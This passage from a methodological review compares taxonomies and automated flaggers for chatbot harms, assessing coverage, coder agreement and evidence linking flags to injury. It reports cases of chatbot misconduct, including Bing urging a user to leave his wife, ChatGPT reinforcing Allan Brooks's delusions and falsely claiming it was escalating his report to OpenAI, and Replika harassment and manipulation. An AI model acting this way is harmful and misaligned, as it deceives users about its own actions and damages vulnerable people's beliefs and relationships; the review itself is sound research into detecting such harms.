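A more basic problem is that incident collections are built around single events. Li and colleagues point out that harms which accumulate over time, such as psychological addiction and isolation, are unlikely to appear in them. A taxonomy with no category for dependence on a chatbot could therefore do well when tested against these collections. Incidents also have to attract attention to be recorded, so the collections are likely to miss a user who gradually stops seeing friends and feels happy about it.

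### RealHarm's incidents and flaggers

Le Jeune and colleagues started from incidents instead of an existing taxonomy. They reviewed over 700 incidents and kept 68 harmful conversations whose text was mostly or entirely public. They derived ten categories from these conversations, including misinformation, privacy violation and "unsettling interaction".

In one *RealHarm* conversation that resembles the invented exchange, Microsoft's Bing chatbot says it tried to persuade a man called Kevin to leave his wife because he "needed someone who could understand him better". *RealHarm* labels this as unsettling interaction and misinformation. The first label fits because its definition covers replies that cause unease or distress. But the user in the invented exchange may feel comforted, in which case the label would not apply, even though the chatbot makes much the same claim about itself. Even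 a taxonomy built from real incidents can describe a harm by a side effect that happened to occur in the reported case.

Le Jeune and colleagues then tested whether existing flaggers would have caught the 68 conversations. They also ran the flaggers on a version of each conversation in which they had corrected the chatbot's replies. For comparison, they gave general-purpose language models the study's ten categories.

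| System | Harmful conversations caught (of 68) | Corrected conversations flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation model | 8 | 0 |
| Llama Guard with a filter for prompt attacks | 29 | 12 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| GPT-4o with RealHarm's categories | 61 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with RealHarm's categories | 60 | 3 |

(The paper's false-positive rates differ from these counts because they divide false alarms by all flags, not by all corrected conversations.)

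The number of incidents the flaggers missed doesn't show how many harms their taxonomies lack. Over a third of the incidents involved misinformation, which is hard to catch without a reliable source of facts. Several flaggers could not read a whole conversation, and some presumably missed harms that their categories covered.

The language models' high scores are just as hard to interpret. The models read whole conversations, and their categories came from the same incidents they were tested on, so a good fit was almost guaranteed. A researcher could isolate the effect of the taxonomy by testing the same model with Llama Guard's categories and then with RealHarm's, using incidents that neither team had used.

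### Clustering conversations

A program can help find gaps in a taxonomy by sorting far more conversations than people could read. It represents each conversation as a list of numbers, so that conversations with similar wording and subjects have similar lists, and then groups them into clusters. People read a few conversations from each cluster, describe any harm they find, and check whether the taxonomy has a category for it.

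The main weakness of clustering is that it tends to group conversations by subject, while the same harm can occur in conversations about any subject. The invented exchange would probably be grouped with other conversations about quarrels with friends, most of them harmless. If one in 100 conversations in that cluster contained a similar reply, someone who read ten of them would have about a 90% chance of seeing none. The number of clusters also matters, since too few will hide a rare harm in a large cluster and too many will split it across several small ones.

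To avoid grouping conversations by subject, researchers can have a language model summarise how the chatbot treated the user, without mentioning the subject, and then cluster the summaries. Replies in which the chatbot presents itself as better than other people might then fall into one cluster, whether the user was discussing a quarrel or a new job. But if the model leaves that comparison out of its summary, clustering can't recover it. Clustering is therefore useful for finding gaps in a taxonomy, but finding no new clusters is only weak evidence that the taxonomy has no gaps.

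### Comparing one list with others

Comparing a taxonomy with others can also reveal gaps. Slattery and colleagues found that the frameworks they reviewed covered an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains in their own taxonomy, with a range from 1 to 20. MIT CSAIL reported that 76% of the frameworks in the 2024 version of the review covered the safety and failures of AI systems, but only 41% covered human-computer interaction, the domain that includes emotional dependence.

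Low coverage isn't necessarily a fault, because some frameworks deal only with language models and have no reason to cover every AI risk. High coverage can also mislead. The subdomain "overreliance and unsafe use" includes both emotional dependence and trusting an AI system in a medical emergency, so a framework that mentions only medical emergencies can count as covering it.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) shows that the repository has grown from about 770 risk categories to over 1,700 since 2024, but its taxonomy has gained only one subdomain. This suggests that the subdomains either cover most of what people write about or are broad enough to fit almost anything. Comparing frameworks also won't reveal a harm that all of them overlook.

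Comparing taxonomies can still show what one lacks for a new purpose. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 categories, each with five severity levels, for rating reports in the AI Incident Database. Ten are based on a taxonomy from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe) and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

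MIT does not explain the additions, but CSET's annotation guide suggests a likely reason. Annotators count injuries only under physical health and safety, and they have no question directly about psychological harm. They record misinformation, promotion of self-harm and sexual abuse material as "detrimental content", which the guide describes as often not harmful in itself, though it can lead to harm. An annotator can therefore record that an incident involved such content without rating how badly it hurt anyone. MIT's tracker rates severity separately for each type of harm, so it probably needed separate categories for these harms.

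MIT acknowledges that even with 13 categories, the tracker doesn't capture harms that build up over many events, such as the displacement of workers.

### When to stop adding categories

No test can prove that a taxonomy is complete, so its developers need another reason to stop working on it. *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) proposed objective and subjective stopping conditions that researchers in many fields now use. *Issue Tracking Ecosystems* (2025), a study of software project records, explains that the objective conditions determine when a taxonomy is finished, while the subjective ones concern its quality.

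The objective conditions include having examined every case or a representative sample, and having added, merged or split no categories in the last round. The subjective conditions ask whether the taxonomy is:

- concise enough not to overwhelm its users
- robust enough to separate cases that differ in interesting ways
- comprehensive, so that it can classify every case in the domain
- extendable when something new appears
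- explanatory, so that a label tells the reader something useful about the case.

Authors have to decide for themselves what counts as a representative sample, how many categories are too many, and which differences are interesting. They also choose which conditions to apply. *How Students (Mis)understand Conditionals and Loops* (2026), a taxonomy of beginners' programming errors, uses six objective conditions selected from Nickerson and colleagues' examples.

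Even the objective conditions depend on a team's choices. If 2.4% of harmful conversations contain a new kind of harm, a round of 20 harmful conversations has a 62% chance of requiring no new category. A team could therefore meet the condition that a round require no new category by keeping its rounds short. An "other" category would likewise satisfy a literal reading of "comprehensive", although the label would explain very little.

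The conditions can also conflict, since adding a category to make a list more comprehensive makes it less concise. In the example of 500 conversations, adding 12 categories might cover another 12 conversations in the next 500. If the longer list led coders to mislabel an extra 3% of the other 488, it would create about 15 new errors. In a flagger that runs a separate yes-or-no check for each category, a longer list produces more false alarms. Twelve more checks, each wrongly flagging 0.5% of harmless conversations, would together flag nearly 6% of them if the errors were independent.

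Some gaps in a taxonomy are worse than others, so counting errors isn't enough to judge its coverage. Confusing two neighbouring kinds of insult may not change how an operator responds, while having no category for replies that encourage suicide could lead to deaths. *A compendium and evaluation of taxonomy quality attributes* (Unterkalmsteiner and Adbeen, 2023) collects measurements for seven qualities of a taxonomy but leaves empirical validation to future work. For now, a team has to judge how much consistency it will give up for better coverage.

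A sensible rule is to add a category when the missing harm is severe, common or needs a different response from similar harms. Other new harms can stay in "other", each with a short written description, so that coders recognise the next case and the team can count them. By this rule, a company with a companion app should have a category for chatbots that rank themselves above a user's friends, even if the behaviour is rare, because it needs a different response, which is to change how the chatbot talks about other people.

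## Whether flagged behaviour amounts to harm

A company's flagger could find every case of a chatbot ranking itself above a user's friends without anyone knowing whether those users come to harm. The flagger's category describes a behaviour, which in the invented exchange is telling the user that other people don't listen as well. The behaviour may create a risk, such as a higher chance that the user stops seeing friends. An injury is the damage itself, such as depression after months without company. A flagger works from text, so it can detect the behaviour directly, but it can detect an injury only if the user writes about it. Estimating the risk requires measuring how often injury follows the behaviour.

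### Acts and their effects

Many taxonomies put behaviours and injuries in the same list. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) separate them using the philosopher J. L. Austin's 1962 theory, which treats speaking as a way of doing something. A person who asks "Can you pass the salt?" makes a request, whether or not anyone passes it. Austin called the request an illocutionary act. If someone then passes the salt, that result is a perlocutionary effect.

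Corvi and colleagues apply this to representational harms, in which a system portrays a social group less favourably than others or ignores its existence. They class stereotyping, demeaning and erasure as acts, which coders can look for in text, and the harms as the effects of those acts, such as a change in what readers believe about a group.

An earlier taxonomy by Su Lin Blodgett contains both acts and effects. It includes stereotyping, which is an act, and "lack of public participation", which is the effect of people becoming less able to take part in public debate. Corvi and colleagues conclude that nobody can measure this effect from a system's outputs alone. They suggest studying how people behave over time under different experimental conditions.

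Their own framework does not fully separate acts from effects. They hold that a stereotyping output entrenches a harmful social hierarchy as soon as the system generates it. By that definition every such output does harm, apparently even if nobody reads it, so no study could find the act without the harm. This may be a reasonable way to describe injustice, but it can't establish whether a particular person was hurt.

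The distinction between behaviour and harm is still useful for writing categories. "Claims to be better company than the user's friends" describes only an act, but "Fosters dependence" also includes an effect, so a coder who reads it literally has to decide whether the user became dependent. If the codebook describes only what the chatbot does, coders can avoid that judgement and researchers can measure dependence separately.

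### The Taxonomy of Relational Risks

Nguyen and colleagues similarly separate behaviours from harms in their taxonomy. The 14 overreliance behaviours and the 35 harms come from different literature searches. For the behaviours, the team screened 417 papers, kept 44 and turned psychological ideas such as dependence into behaviours a coder could see in a single message. For the harms, it kept 69 papers on what goes wrong in friendships, romances, therapy and relationships with AI.

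The team applied both lists to conversations donated by adult users of Character.AI and Replika. It removed 41 role-play transcripts, which left 114 from 110 people. Five of the authors, from computer science and communication, labelled the transcripts independently, then reviewed the combined labels and could dispute any of them. They kept a label if most of the five supported it.

Coders could mark a harm only if the conversation linked it to the chatbot. The chatbot had to have caused or worsened the harm, or the harm had to result from an event in the user's relationship with the chatbot or from the user's reliance on it. Coders did not count distress about something else that the user mentioned, and they left out cases with too little evidence of a link. For example, one man told Replika that his wife had cheated on him, and it responded by asking for his name. Under this rule, his distress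 at not being listened to is a relational harm, but his grief over the marriage does not count.

Overreliance appeared in 72 of the 114 conversations (63.2%), but observable harm appeared in only 12 (10.5%). At least 60 of the 72 conversations with overreliance therefore contained no observable harm. Treating the overreliance rate as the rate of harm would overstate observable harm sixfold.

Thirteen of the 35 harms never appeared, including isolation, the harm that the invented exchange suggests. Its absence is weak evidence that these users were not isolated, because someone who has stopped seeing people may not tell the chatbot.

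Some of the harms coders found are debatable. One woman felt bad after a conversation led her to realise that she shouldn't have made fun of her boyfriend's interests. Coders counted this as a negative emotion linked to the chatbot, although a good friend might have prompted the same regret.

The two lists also overlap. The behaviour "emotional dependence" is defined as relying on the AI for comfort and support, and the harm "dependency" as relying on it for support, care or guidance, with a note that this can become problematic when excessive. A single message can fit both definitions. The two labels occurred together 11 times, but the overlap in definitions would produce that result even if depending on a chatbot harmed no one.

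Agreement before the discussion looks good, with a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76 across the 36 of 49 categories for which the team could calculate it. The published percent agreement is hard to reconcile with these figures. For exclusivity claims, alpha is 0.712, yet coders agreed on only 67.0% of decisions. Expected disagreement on a yes-or-no label is at most about 0.5, so 33% disagreement should give an alpha no higher than 1 − 0.33 / 0.5 = 0.34. The two figures must come from different sets of decisions. Perhaps the percentages leave out messages that no coder marked, but the paper does not explain the difference.

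Nguyen and colleagues tested how well three open language models detected 14 behaviours, alone and voting together, with several kinds of prompt. They called a result satisfactory if F1 was at least 0.70 for the behaviour and at least 0.80 when averaged over "yes" and "no" labels. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one combination of models and prompt met both standards. However, they tried 24 combinations per behaviour, and the best of 24 will usually score higher than it would on new messages.

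Every combination missed the other two behaviours, compulsively returning to the chatbot and feeling no need to talk to other people. These two behaviours had only six examples in total, but they are arguably the closest to injury. The team built no detectors for the 35 harms, so even a perfect score in these tests would show only that a model can recognise overreliance.

### Anthropic's disempowerment study

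*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes potential from actual harm in a much larger sample of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic. The study treats people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

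Sharma and colleagues mostly measure the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values. They compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient understands, which creates potential for harm even if the doctor always acts in the patient's interest.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the potential for distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions on four levels. For beliefs, they are:

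| Level | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| None | Gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings |
| Mild | Flatters the user or lets a minor factual error pass |
| Moderate | Validates questionable beliefs or gives biased information |
| Severe | Confirms delusional beliefs or gives fabricated information |

The model also rated four "amplifying factors", such as vulnerability and attachment, which the study doesn't count as disempowerment. It would probably rate the user's message in the invented exchange as moderate attachment, since the example for that level is "you understand me better than anyone". The study would then have recorded a circumstance that may raise the risk of harm, but no actual harm.

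Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Where the potential for disempowerment was at least moderate, the model also checked for signs that it had actually occurred, such as users acting on a false belief or expressing regret. Some users, for example, wrote "it wasn't me" about messages that Claude had drafted and they had sent. The model detected actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%. It detected no actual distortion of value judgements.

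Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, because people may not notice a harm or may never return to the conversation to mention it. But false flags would raise the rates, and the validation can't rule out a large number of them.

In the main check, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, making 350 judgements. Opus gave the same rating in 74.29% of them and came within one level in 96.29%. The body of the paper reports only the within-one-level figure, and the exact-match figure is in an appendix.

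Within-one accuracy is lenient on a scale with only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). A program that rated everything "mild" would fail only where the person had chosen "severe". If the person had used the four levels equally often, this program would score 75% and random guessing 62.5%. If a tenth of the person's ratings were severe, the program would score 90%, about the same as the 90.29% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the other model tested.

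Within-one accuracy also counts as successes some errors that affect the results. Opus matched the person on 260 judgements, missed by one level on 77 and missed by more on 13. Many of the study's findings combine moderate and severe ratings, so an error between mild and moderate moves a conversation into or out of that group. Because only one person did the rating, there is no way to tell whether a second person would have matched the first any better than Opus did.

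Fifty conversations are far too few to measure the rate of false flags for something this rare. A cheaper model screened the 1.5 million conversations and passed 110,233 to Opus. If Opus wrongly rated 1% of those as severe for distorted beliefs, it would produce about 1,100 false cases, nearly as many as the total of about 1,140 that the study found.

The check on actual disempowerment was weaker still. Sharma and colleagues found "a handful" of positive examples among conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down. They revised the prompts until the model's output matched their view of those examples. They argue that a model prone to false flags would have produced many spurious cases when they searched the larger collection.

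That argument supports a low rate of false flags across all conversations. But when harms are this rare, false flags can still make up a large share of what the model flags. The study describes about 7,200 conversations with at least moderate potential for distorted beliefs. If the model wrongly flagged 5% of those in which no actual distortion had occurred, nearly half of the roughly 720 reported cases would be false. Reading a random sample of the flagged conversations would give a direct estimate of the share that are false. Privacy rules kept people from reading ordinary conversations, but a person labelled some from the thumbs collection, so a check there seems feasible.

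### Criterion validity and known groups

Both studies look for harm in the same text as the behaviour. Criterion validity is the degree to which a label matches or predicts independent evidence of harm from outside that text, such as a hospital admission, a clinical interview or a drop in the number of days someone sees friends.

User satisfaction is a poor sign of whether a conversation was harmful, because people can enjoy a conversation that misleads them. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, warns against relying on transcripts alone, since two users can write similar things in very different mental states. Some of the patients at highest risk also say the least, so their transcripts may reveal little.

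Researchers can test criterion validity with relatively few resources by comparing known groups. They check whether the flagger marks people known to have been harmed more often than similar people who were not. Both groups should have used the same chatbot about as much, in the same period. Otherwise the flagger may only be separating heavy users from light ones, or one version of a chatbot from another.

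Nguyen and colleagues' data could provide a rough version of this test, though the same coders judged both behaviour and harm. They don't report how many of the 12 conversations with harm were among the 72 with overreliance. If all 12 were, the harm rate would be 17% with overreliance and zero without it. If only eight were, the rates would be 11% and 10%, and overreliance would be almost useless as a warning sign. They also state that their study can't show whether the behaviours cause or reliably predict harm.

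### Allan Brooks's transcripts

In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. The episode lasted nearly a month. Brooks later told OpenAI that it had a "severe psychological impact" on him, and Fortune (2025) reports that he worried he had an undiagnosed mental disorder.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed more than a million words of the transcripts with Brooks's permission. Adler (2025), *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. OpenAI had developed these tools in research with MIT and released them publicly. According to Futurism, they flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming his uniqueness. According to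 *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, both figures come from a sample of 200 messages.

These rates are good evidence of how ChatGPT responded to Brooks, but weak evidence that the flags pick out people who are being harmed, because a chatbot may agree just as consistently with someone planning a holiday. To test this, a researcher would have to run the same flaggers on the chats of heavy users who came to no harm.

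Suppose that 100 of 100,000 heavy users are harmed, and that a flagger marks 90 of them because most of the replies they received were too agreeable. What a flag means then depends on everyone else:

| Unharmed heavy users flagged | Number flagged | Chance that a flagged user is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89,910 | 0.1% |
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.8% |

In the first row, a flagged user is no more likely to be harmed than any other heavy user. In the second, a flagged user is almost 18 times as likely to be harmed, although more than 98% of flagged users are unharmed. A study of harmed users alone would find the same 90% in both cases.

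Some of Adler's findings don't depend on a comparison group. When Brooks wanted to report what had happened, ChatGPT told him that it was escalating the conversation for review inside OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't do this. Falsely telling a distressed user that his report is being escalated is wrong regardless of what happens to other users. Adler also fairly points out that OpenAI could have noticed the pattern with tools it had already built.

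The objection applies equally to larger samples that contain only harmed users, such as the 19 people whose chat logs supplied the delusional-spiral inventory. Such logs can show how a delusion develops over thousands of messages, but not that sycophancy is more common there than in other long conversations. Comparing the same person's messages before and after the delusion began would help somewhat, since it rules out differences between people, but the subject and length of the conversations would probably have changed too.

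Cases that reach journalists or support groups are also likely to be extreme. A flagger that easily distinguishes them from ordinary use might be much worse at detecting a user who is slowly losing touch with friends.

### A study that could link flags to injury

Nguyen and colleagues call for prospective studies, which follow people forward in time. Morrin proposes that users donate transcripts with their consent and that researchers link these to health records. A study along those lines could work as follows:

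1. Recruit heavy users of chatbots and record how they are doing at the start, including their mental health, sleep and contact with friends.
2. Fix the codebook, the flagger and the rule for combining message flags into a flag on a user. Run the flagger on the donated conversations and store the results where the people who will measure outcomes cannot see them.
3. Six months later, have interviewers who have seen neither the flags nor the conversations measure the same things again. Add hospital admissions and self-harm from health records.
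4. Compare flagged users with unflagged users who used chatbots about as much and were in a similar state at the start.

Recording the flags first prevents anyone from adjusting the definition to fit the people who got hurt. The interviewers are kept blind because a question such as "Have you been withdrawing from people?" can draw a different answer if the interviewer expects a yes. The outcome measured should also match the category. For replies like the one in the invented exchange, it would be contact with friends, since a general wellbeing score might miss the change.

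The researchers would have to intervene if a participant appeared to be in immediate danger, so they would need a separate safety check with its own rules for when to do so. Intervening may prevent the predicted injury, so they should report separately on the participants they helped.

Confounding can make a flag predict injury even if the flagged behaviour is harmless. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 users are lonely at the start, and the flagger marks 40% of the lonely users and 5% of the rest. Over the following months, 10% of the lonely users and 1% of the rest become depressed, whether or not they were flagged.

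| | Users | Become depressed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,200 | 84 | 7.0% |
| Not flagged | 8,800 | 196 | 2.2% |

Flagged users become depressed about three times as often, even though the flagged behaviour had no effect on anyone. Researchers could remove the gap by comparing lonely users only with other lonely users, but only if they had measured loneliness at the start.

A flag that predicts depression may be enough for deciding whom to offer help. A company deciding whether to change its chatbot needs to know what causes the depression, and the best evidence would come from an experiment. The company could randomly give some users a version that avoids ranking itself above other people and leave the rest with the current one. Morrin suggests supervised experiments of this kind, such as comparing different levels of sycophancy. An experiment that reduces a suspect behaviour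 is easier to justify than one that increases it.

If one heavy user in 1,000 suffers a serious injury during the study, 10,000 participants will yield about ten cases. Suppose the flagger marks 10% of users, and flagged users have three times the risk of the others. Two or three of the ten injured people would then have a flag, compared with one if the flag were unrelated to injury. But an unrelated flag would also mark two or more of the ten about a quarter of the time, so researchers could not tell from this study whether the flag predicts injury.

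Among 100,000 participants, about 100 would be injured, and about 25 of those would have a flag. The researchers could run the flagger on just the injured people and 400 similar participants who were not injured, using only text written before the injury. About 40 of the 400 would have a flag, so the rates would be 25% and 10%, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

Another option is to measure outcomes that are more common than injury. Morrin recommends asking people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view and how strong their urge to continue is, and then tracking their sleep. A much smaller study could detect changes in these measures. Such changes may lead to injury, but researchers would still have to show that they do.

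The study would raise privacy concerns because it would link intimate conversations to medical records. Morrin's safeguards include collecting as little data as possible, storing names separately and restricting access to secure research environments. Nguyen and colleagues ran their models on their own systems so that no transcript went to an outside company, and they paraphrased every quotation. Neither approach solves the problem that the partners and relatives users write about have not consented.

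Asking for consent also changes who takes part. In the survey that supplied Nguyen and colleagues' data, 167 of 303 users agreed to donate their conversations, and 37 of those provided only screenshots. People with the most troubling conversations may be the least willing to share them. They may also be the most likely to drop out before the second interview, which is another reason to use health records.

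### Flags that need no proof of injury

Some categories should be added without waiting for such a study. If a chatbot gives a suicidal person instructions for self-harm, the person could die, and blocking the reply deprives them of nothing they should have. Waiting to count the deaths before adding this category would be indefensible. Morrin argues for following whole conversations over time, but also considers checks on individual replies essential for acute dangers.

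This argument justifies the category and the block, but the flagger still needs testing. It has to detect dangerous instructions without flagging replies that help someone make their home safer. The number of flags counts dangerous replies, so a company shouldn't present it as the number of people hurt.

A similar argument can cover some relational behaviour. Most people would object to a therapist who told clients that their friends were poor listeners, even if no client ever lost a friend over it. A company could hold its chatbot to the same standard, but it should then openly defend that standard as a claim about how chatbots ought to behave, instead of implying that it has measured harm.

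The argument doesn't extend to most of what users do. The most frequent overreliance behaviour in Nguyen and colleagues' data was sharing details of one's private life, which coders marked 608 times in 35 conversations. At least 23 of those conversations contained no visible harm. Telling a chatbot about a parent's illness doesn't break any rule, so only evidence about outcomes could justify treating it as a warning sign.

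How much evidence a company needs also depends on how it responds to the flag. Nguyen and colleagues argue that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence. In the invented exchange, the user would lose very little if the company removed the chatbot's comparison with other people, and the company could do so on principle. Restricting the user's access could take away a source of comfort just after a quarrel with a friend. Before doing that, the company should know that users with this flag come to harm more often than similar users without it, and that losing access would leave them better off.

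## Published taxonomies compared

Few taxonomies have been through all the tests described so far. Some teams measured agreement between coders, others consulted experts, and a few looked for signs of harm. The first four taxonomies described here come from a standards group, a company's data labellers, Reddit posts by Replika users, and a review of research and journalism.

### The MLCommons list and Llama Guard

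MLCommons built the AILuminate benchmark as a common test for general-purpose chatbots. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes its 12 hazards, which fall into three groups. Physical hazards could directly injure someone, nonphysical ones could do psychological, social or economic damage, and contextual ones depend on the situation. A working group chose the hazards by consensus. Anyone could join it, but most members were researchers and engineers.

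MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* combines 12 hazards with a set of imagined users who might write dangerous prompts, and with rules for deciding whether a reply is "violating". Several language models apply the rules together, and people rate a small share of the replies to check the models' judgments. This check tests the flagger but can't show whether the hazards are the right ones.

Each AILuminate test consists of one prompt and one reply. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out hazards that emerge in long conversations or build up through repeated use, so it can't detect growing dependence or a developing delusion. A new version in February 2025 added French, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). Studies published in 2026 still build on the original list of hazards. Abdelnasser and colleagues,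 who follow the list in SalamahBench, call it a reference point for several leading labs but note that many organisations keep their own definitions.

Meta based Llama Guard's categories on the MLCommons list but didn't copy it exactly. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), a study of attacks on flaggers that read both images and text, reproduces the categories of the Llama Guard 3 Vision version. AILuminate's "specialized advice" category covers elections, finance, health and law, whereas Llama Guard 3 Vision's covers financial, medical and legal advice and guidance on unsafe activities, so evidence that coders agree on one definition may not apply to the other. Indira Saravanan and Fraser dropped specialized advice when they adapted the MLCommons list for *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) because they considered it "often poorly defined".

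### Nvidia's Aegis 2.0

Shaona Ghosh, first author of the AILuminate paper, also led the work on Nvidia's taxonomy. For *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) started from lists by OpenAI, Google, Meta and MLCommons and kept 12 core categories where these overlapped. This makes comparison easier, but the new taxonomy would also lack any harm that all four lists had missed.

The team partly solved this problem by letting annotators choose "other" and describe the hazard in their own words. It then turned these descriptions into nine more categories, including fraud, malware and manipulation. The chatbot's reply in the invented exchange could count as manipulation, but it fits none of the 12 core categories.

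The extra categories also seem to have helped the flagger tell safe from unsafe text. Without them, its average F1 on four tests fell from 0.803 to 0.787. On OpenAI's moderation data, however, the flagger did better without them (0.789 against 0.759).

Twelve annotators in the United States, with backgrounds in engineering or creative writing, labelled the data. Each sample got at least three labels, and agreement was about 74%, not corrected for chance. The annotators judged whole dialogues, so the reference labels for replies depend partly on three language models, which the team used to decide whether the reply in an unsafe dialogue was itself harmful.

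Nvidia's flagger reached an F1 of 0.87 on both prompts and replies from the Aegis test set. Llama Guard 3, which starts from the same base model, reached 0.77 on prompts and 0.66 on replies. Nvidia had trained its flagger on examples labelled under the same definitions as the test set, which gave it an advantage. Nvidia also reports 92% accuracy in predicting categories on OpenAI's data, but it counts any prediction within the same broad theme as the reference label as correct, so the figure doesn't show whether the flagger can separate neighbouring categories.

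The dataset is mostly in English, and all the replies that weren't deliberate refusals came from one small model. Threats and sexual content involving minors were underrepresented, and Ghosh and colleagues were still collecting examples of both.

### Zhang and colleagues' companion taxonomy

*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the Replika analysis mentioned at the start, and it introduced the four roles a chatbot can play, from perpetrator to enabler. It draws on 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 users posted on Reddit between 2017 and 2023, mostly as screenshots.

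Their first codebook came from existing lists of AI harms. When two researchers tried it on 400 entries, they found that it focused on consequences, such as financial loss, and had no place for manipulation, sexual harassment or infidelity. They rebuilt it around what the chatbot does, borrowing from research on human relationships. The final version has 13 behaviours in six categories:

| Category | Share of harmful excerpts |
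|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% |
| Relational transgression (disregard, control, manipulation, infidelity) | 25.9% |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 18.7% |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% |

The two researchers reached a kappa above 0.67 in every category on 400 new entries. They then divided another 1,200 entries between them and found no new kind of harm. GPT-4o coded the whole collection, with a kappa of 0.66 against the human labels for 2,000 entries.

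GPT-4o probably flagged too much. People found harm in 454 of 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts, or 22.7%, while the published total for the whole collection is 10,371, or 29.3%. Sampling error could explain a gap of about two percentage points, but this one is 6.6. At the human rate, the collection would contain about 8,000 harmful excerpts. Zhang and colleagues also had people check 30 flagged excerpts from each category, which gave a kappa of 0.75, but checking only flagged excerpts can't measure how much harm GPT-4o missed.

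Users chose what to post, so the collection is skewed towards striking moments. Some had armed Replika with virtual weapons to see what it would do. A user comforted by a reply such as "Other people don't listen to you the way I do" would have less reason to share it. The taxonomy could still classify that reply, probably as manipulation, but it has no categories for the user's behaviour, such as turning down invitations from friends.

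### Markham and colleagues' review of chatbot harms

Markham, Remfry and colleagues, in *A broad taxonomy of AI chatbot harms caused to individual users*, reviewed academic and media sources from 2024 and 2025. They included journalism because chatbots are new and changing quickly. From these sources they identified 11 groups of harm:

- physical and mental harm
- dependence on the chatbot, including addiction
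- effects on users' relationships with other people
- weaker critical thinking
- more uniform language
- emotional manipulation
- financial exploitation
- misuse of personal data
- false information
- sexual content
- demographic bias

This list covers effects that most flagger taxonomies omit, such as the impact on critical thinking. But it mixes acts with effects, which would cause problems for coders. The invented exchange might count as emotional manipulation from its text alone. It would count as an impact on real relationships only if the user later withdrew from friends, and the transcript doesn't show whether that happened.

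The review deliberately leaves out harms to society, rights and the environment. Narrative reviews don't have to cover every relevant source, so this one can show that someone has described a harm but not that its list is complete. Markham and colleagues present the list as a starting point and invite additions, and the preprint is already in its second version.

### Thirteen taxonomies side by side

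In the table, "not reported" means that a result is missing and does not imply a poor one. A team may have done the work without publishing it, or published it elsewhere.

| Taxonomy | Source of categories | Expert review | Test of coverage | Human agreement | Flagger agreement | Link to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues, AILuminate | Consensus of a working group | Input from specialists | Not reported | Not reported | People check a small share of replies | Not reported |
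| Ghosh and colleagues, Aegis 2.0 | Overlap of existing lists; annotators' notes | Not reported | "Other" notes led to nine categories | About 74% | F1 of 0.87 | Not reported |
| Zhang and colleagues | Harm lists, relationship research, Replika excerpts | Not reported | Nothing new in last 1,200 entries | Kappa above 0.67 in every category | Kappa 0.66 | Users' reactions in their posts |
| Markham and colleagues | Review of research and journalism | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
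| OpenAI's guides | Company guides for three areas | Clinicians judged replies | Not reported | 71% to 77%, on replies | Not reported | Not reported |
| Cisco's definitions | Drafts by models, edited by staff | Not reported | Not reported | 23 to 301 disputes per 1,000 on intent | F1 of 0.65 for harassment | Not reported |
| Delusional-spiral inventory | Chat logs of 19 users | Not reported | Saturation claimed | Kappa 0.613 | Kappa 0.566 | Users or families reported harm |
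| MIRROR-Eval | Research team's rubric | Six experts voted on definitions | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Chandra and colleagues | 290 accounts from users | Seven lived-experience experts | Discussed in workshops | Not reported | Not reported | Users' own accounts |
| AIAAIC | Existing lists and recorded incidents | Not reported | One new harm in 499 incidents | Alpha used to find disputes | Not reported | Recorded incidents |
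| MIT AI Risk Repository | 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks | 272 experts ranked risks | Revised until relevant risks fitted | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Relational risks | Two literature searches | Not reported | Not reported | Median alpha 0.76 | 12 of 14 behaviours met the F1 targets | Harm visible in 12 of 114 conversations |
| Disempowerment | Researchers' definition | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 74% exact match with one person | Signs in the same conversation |

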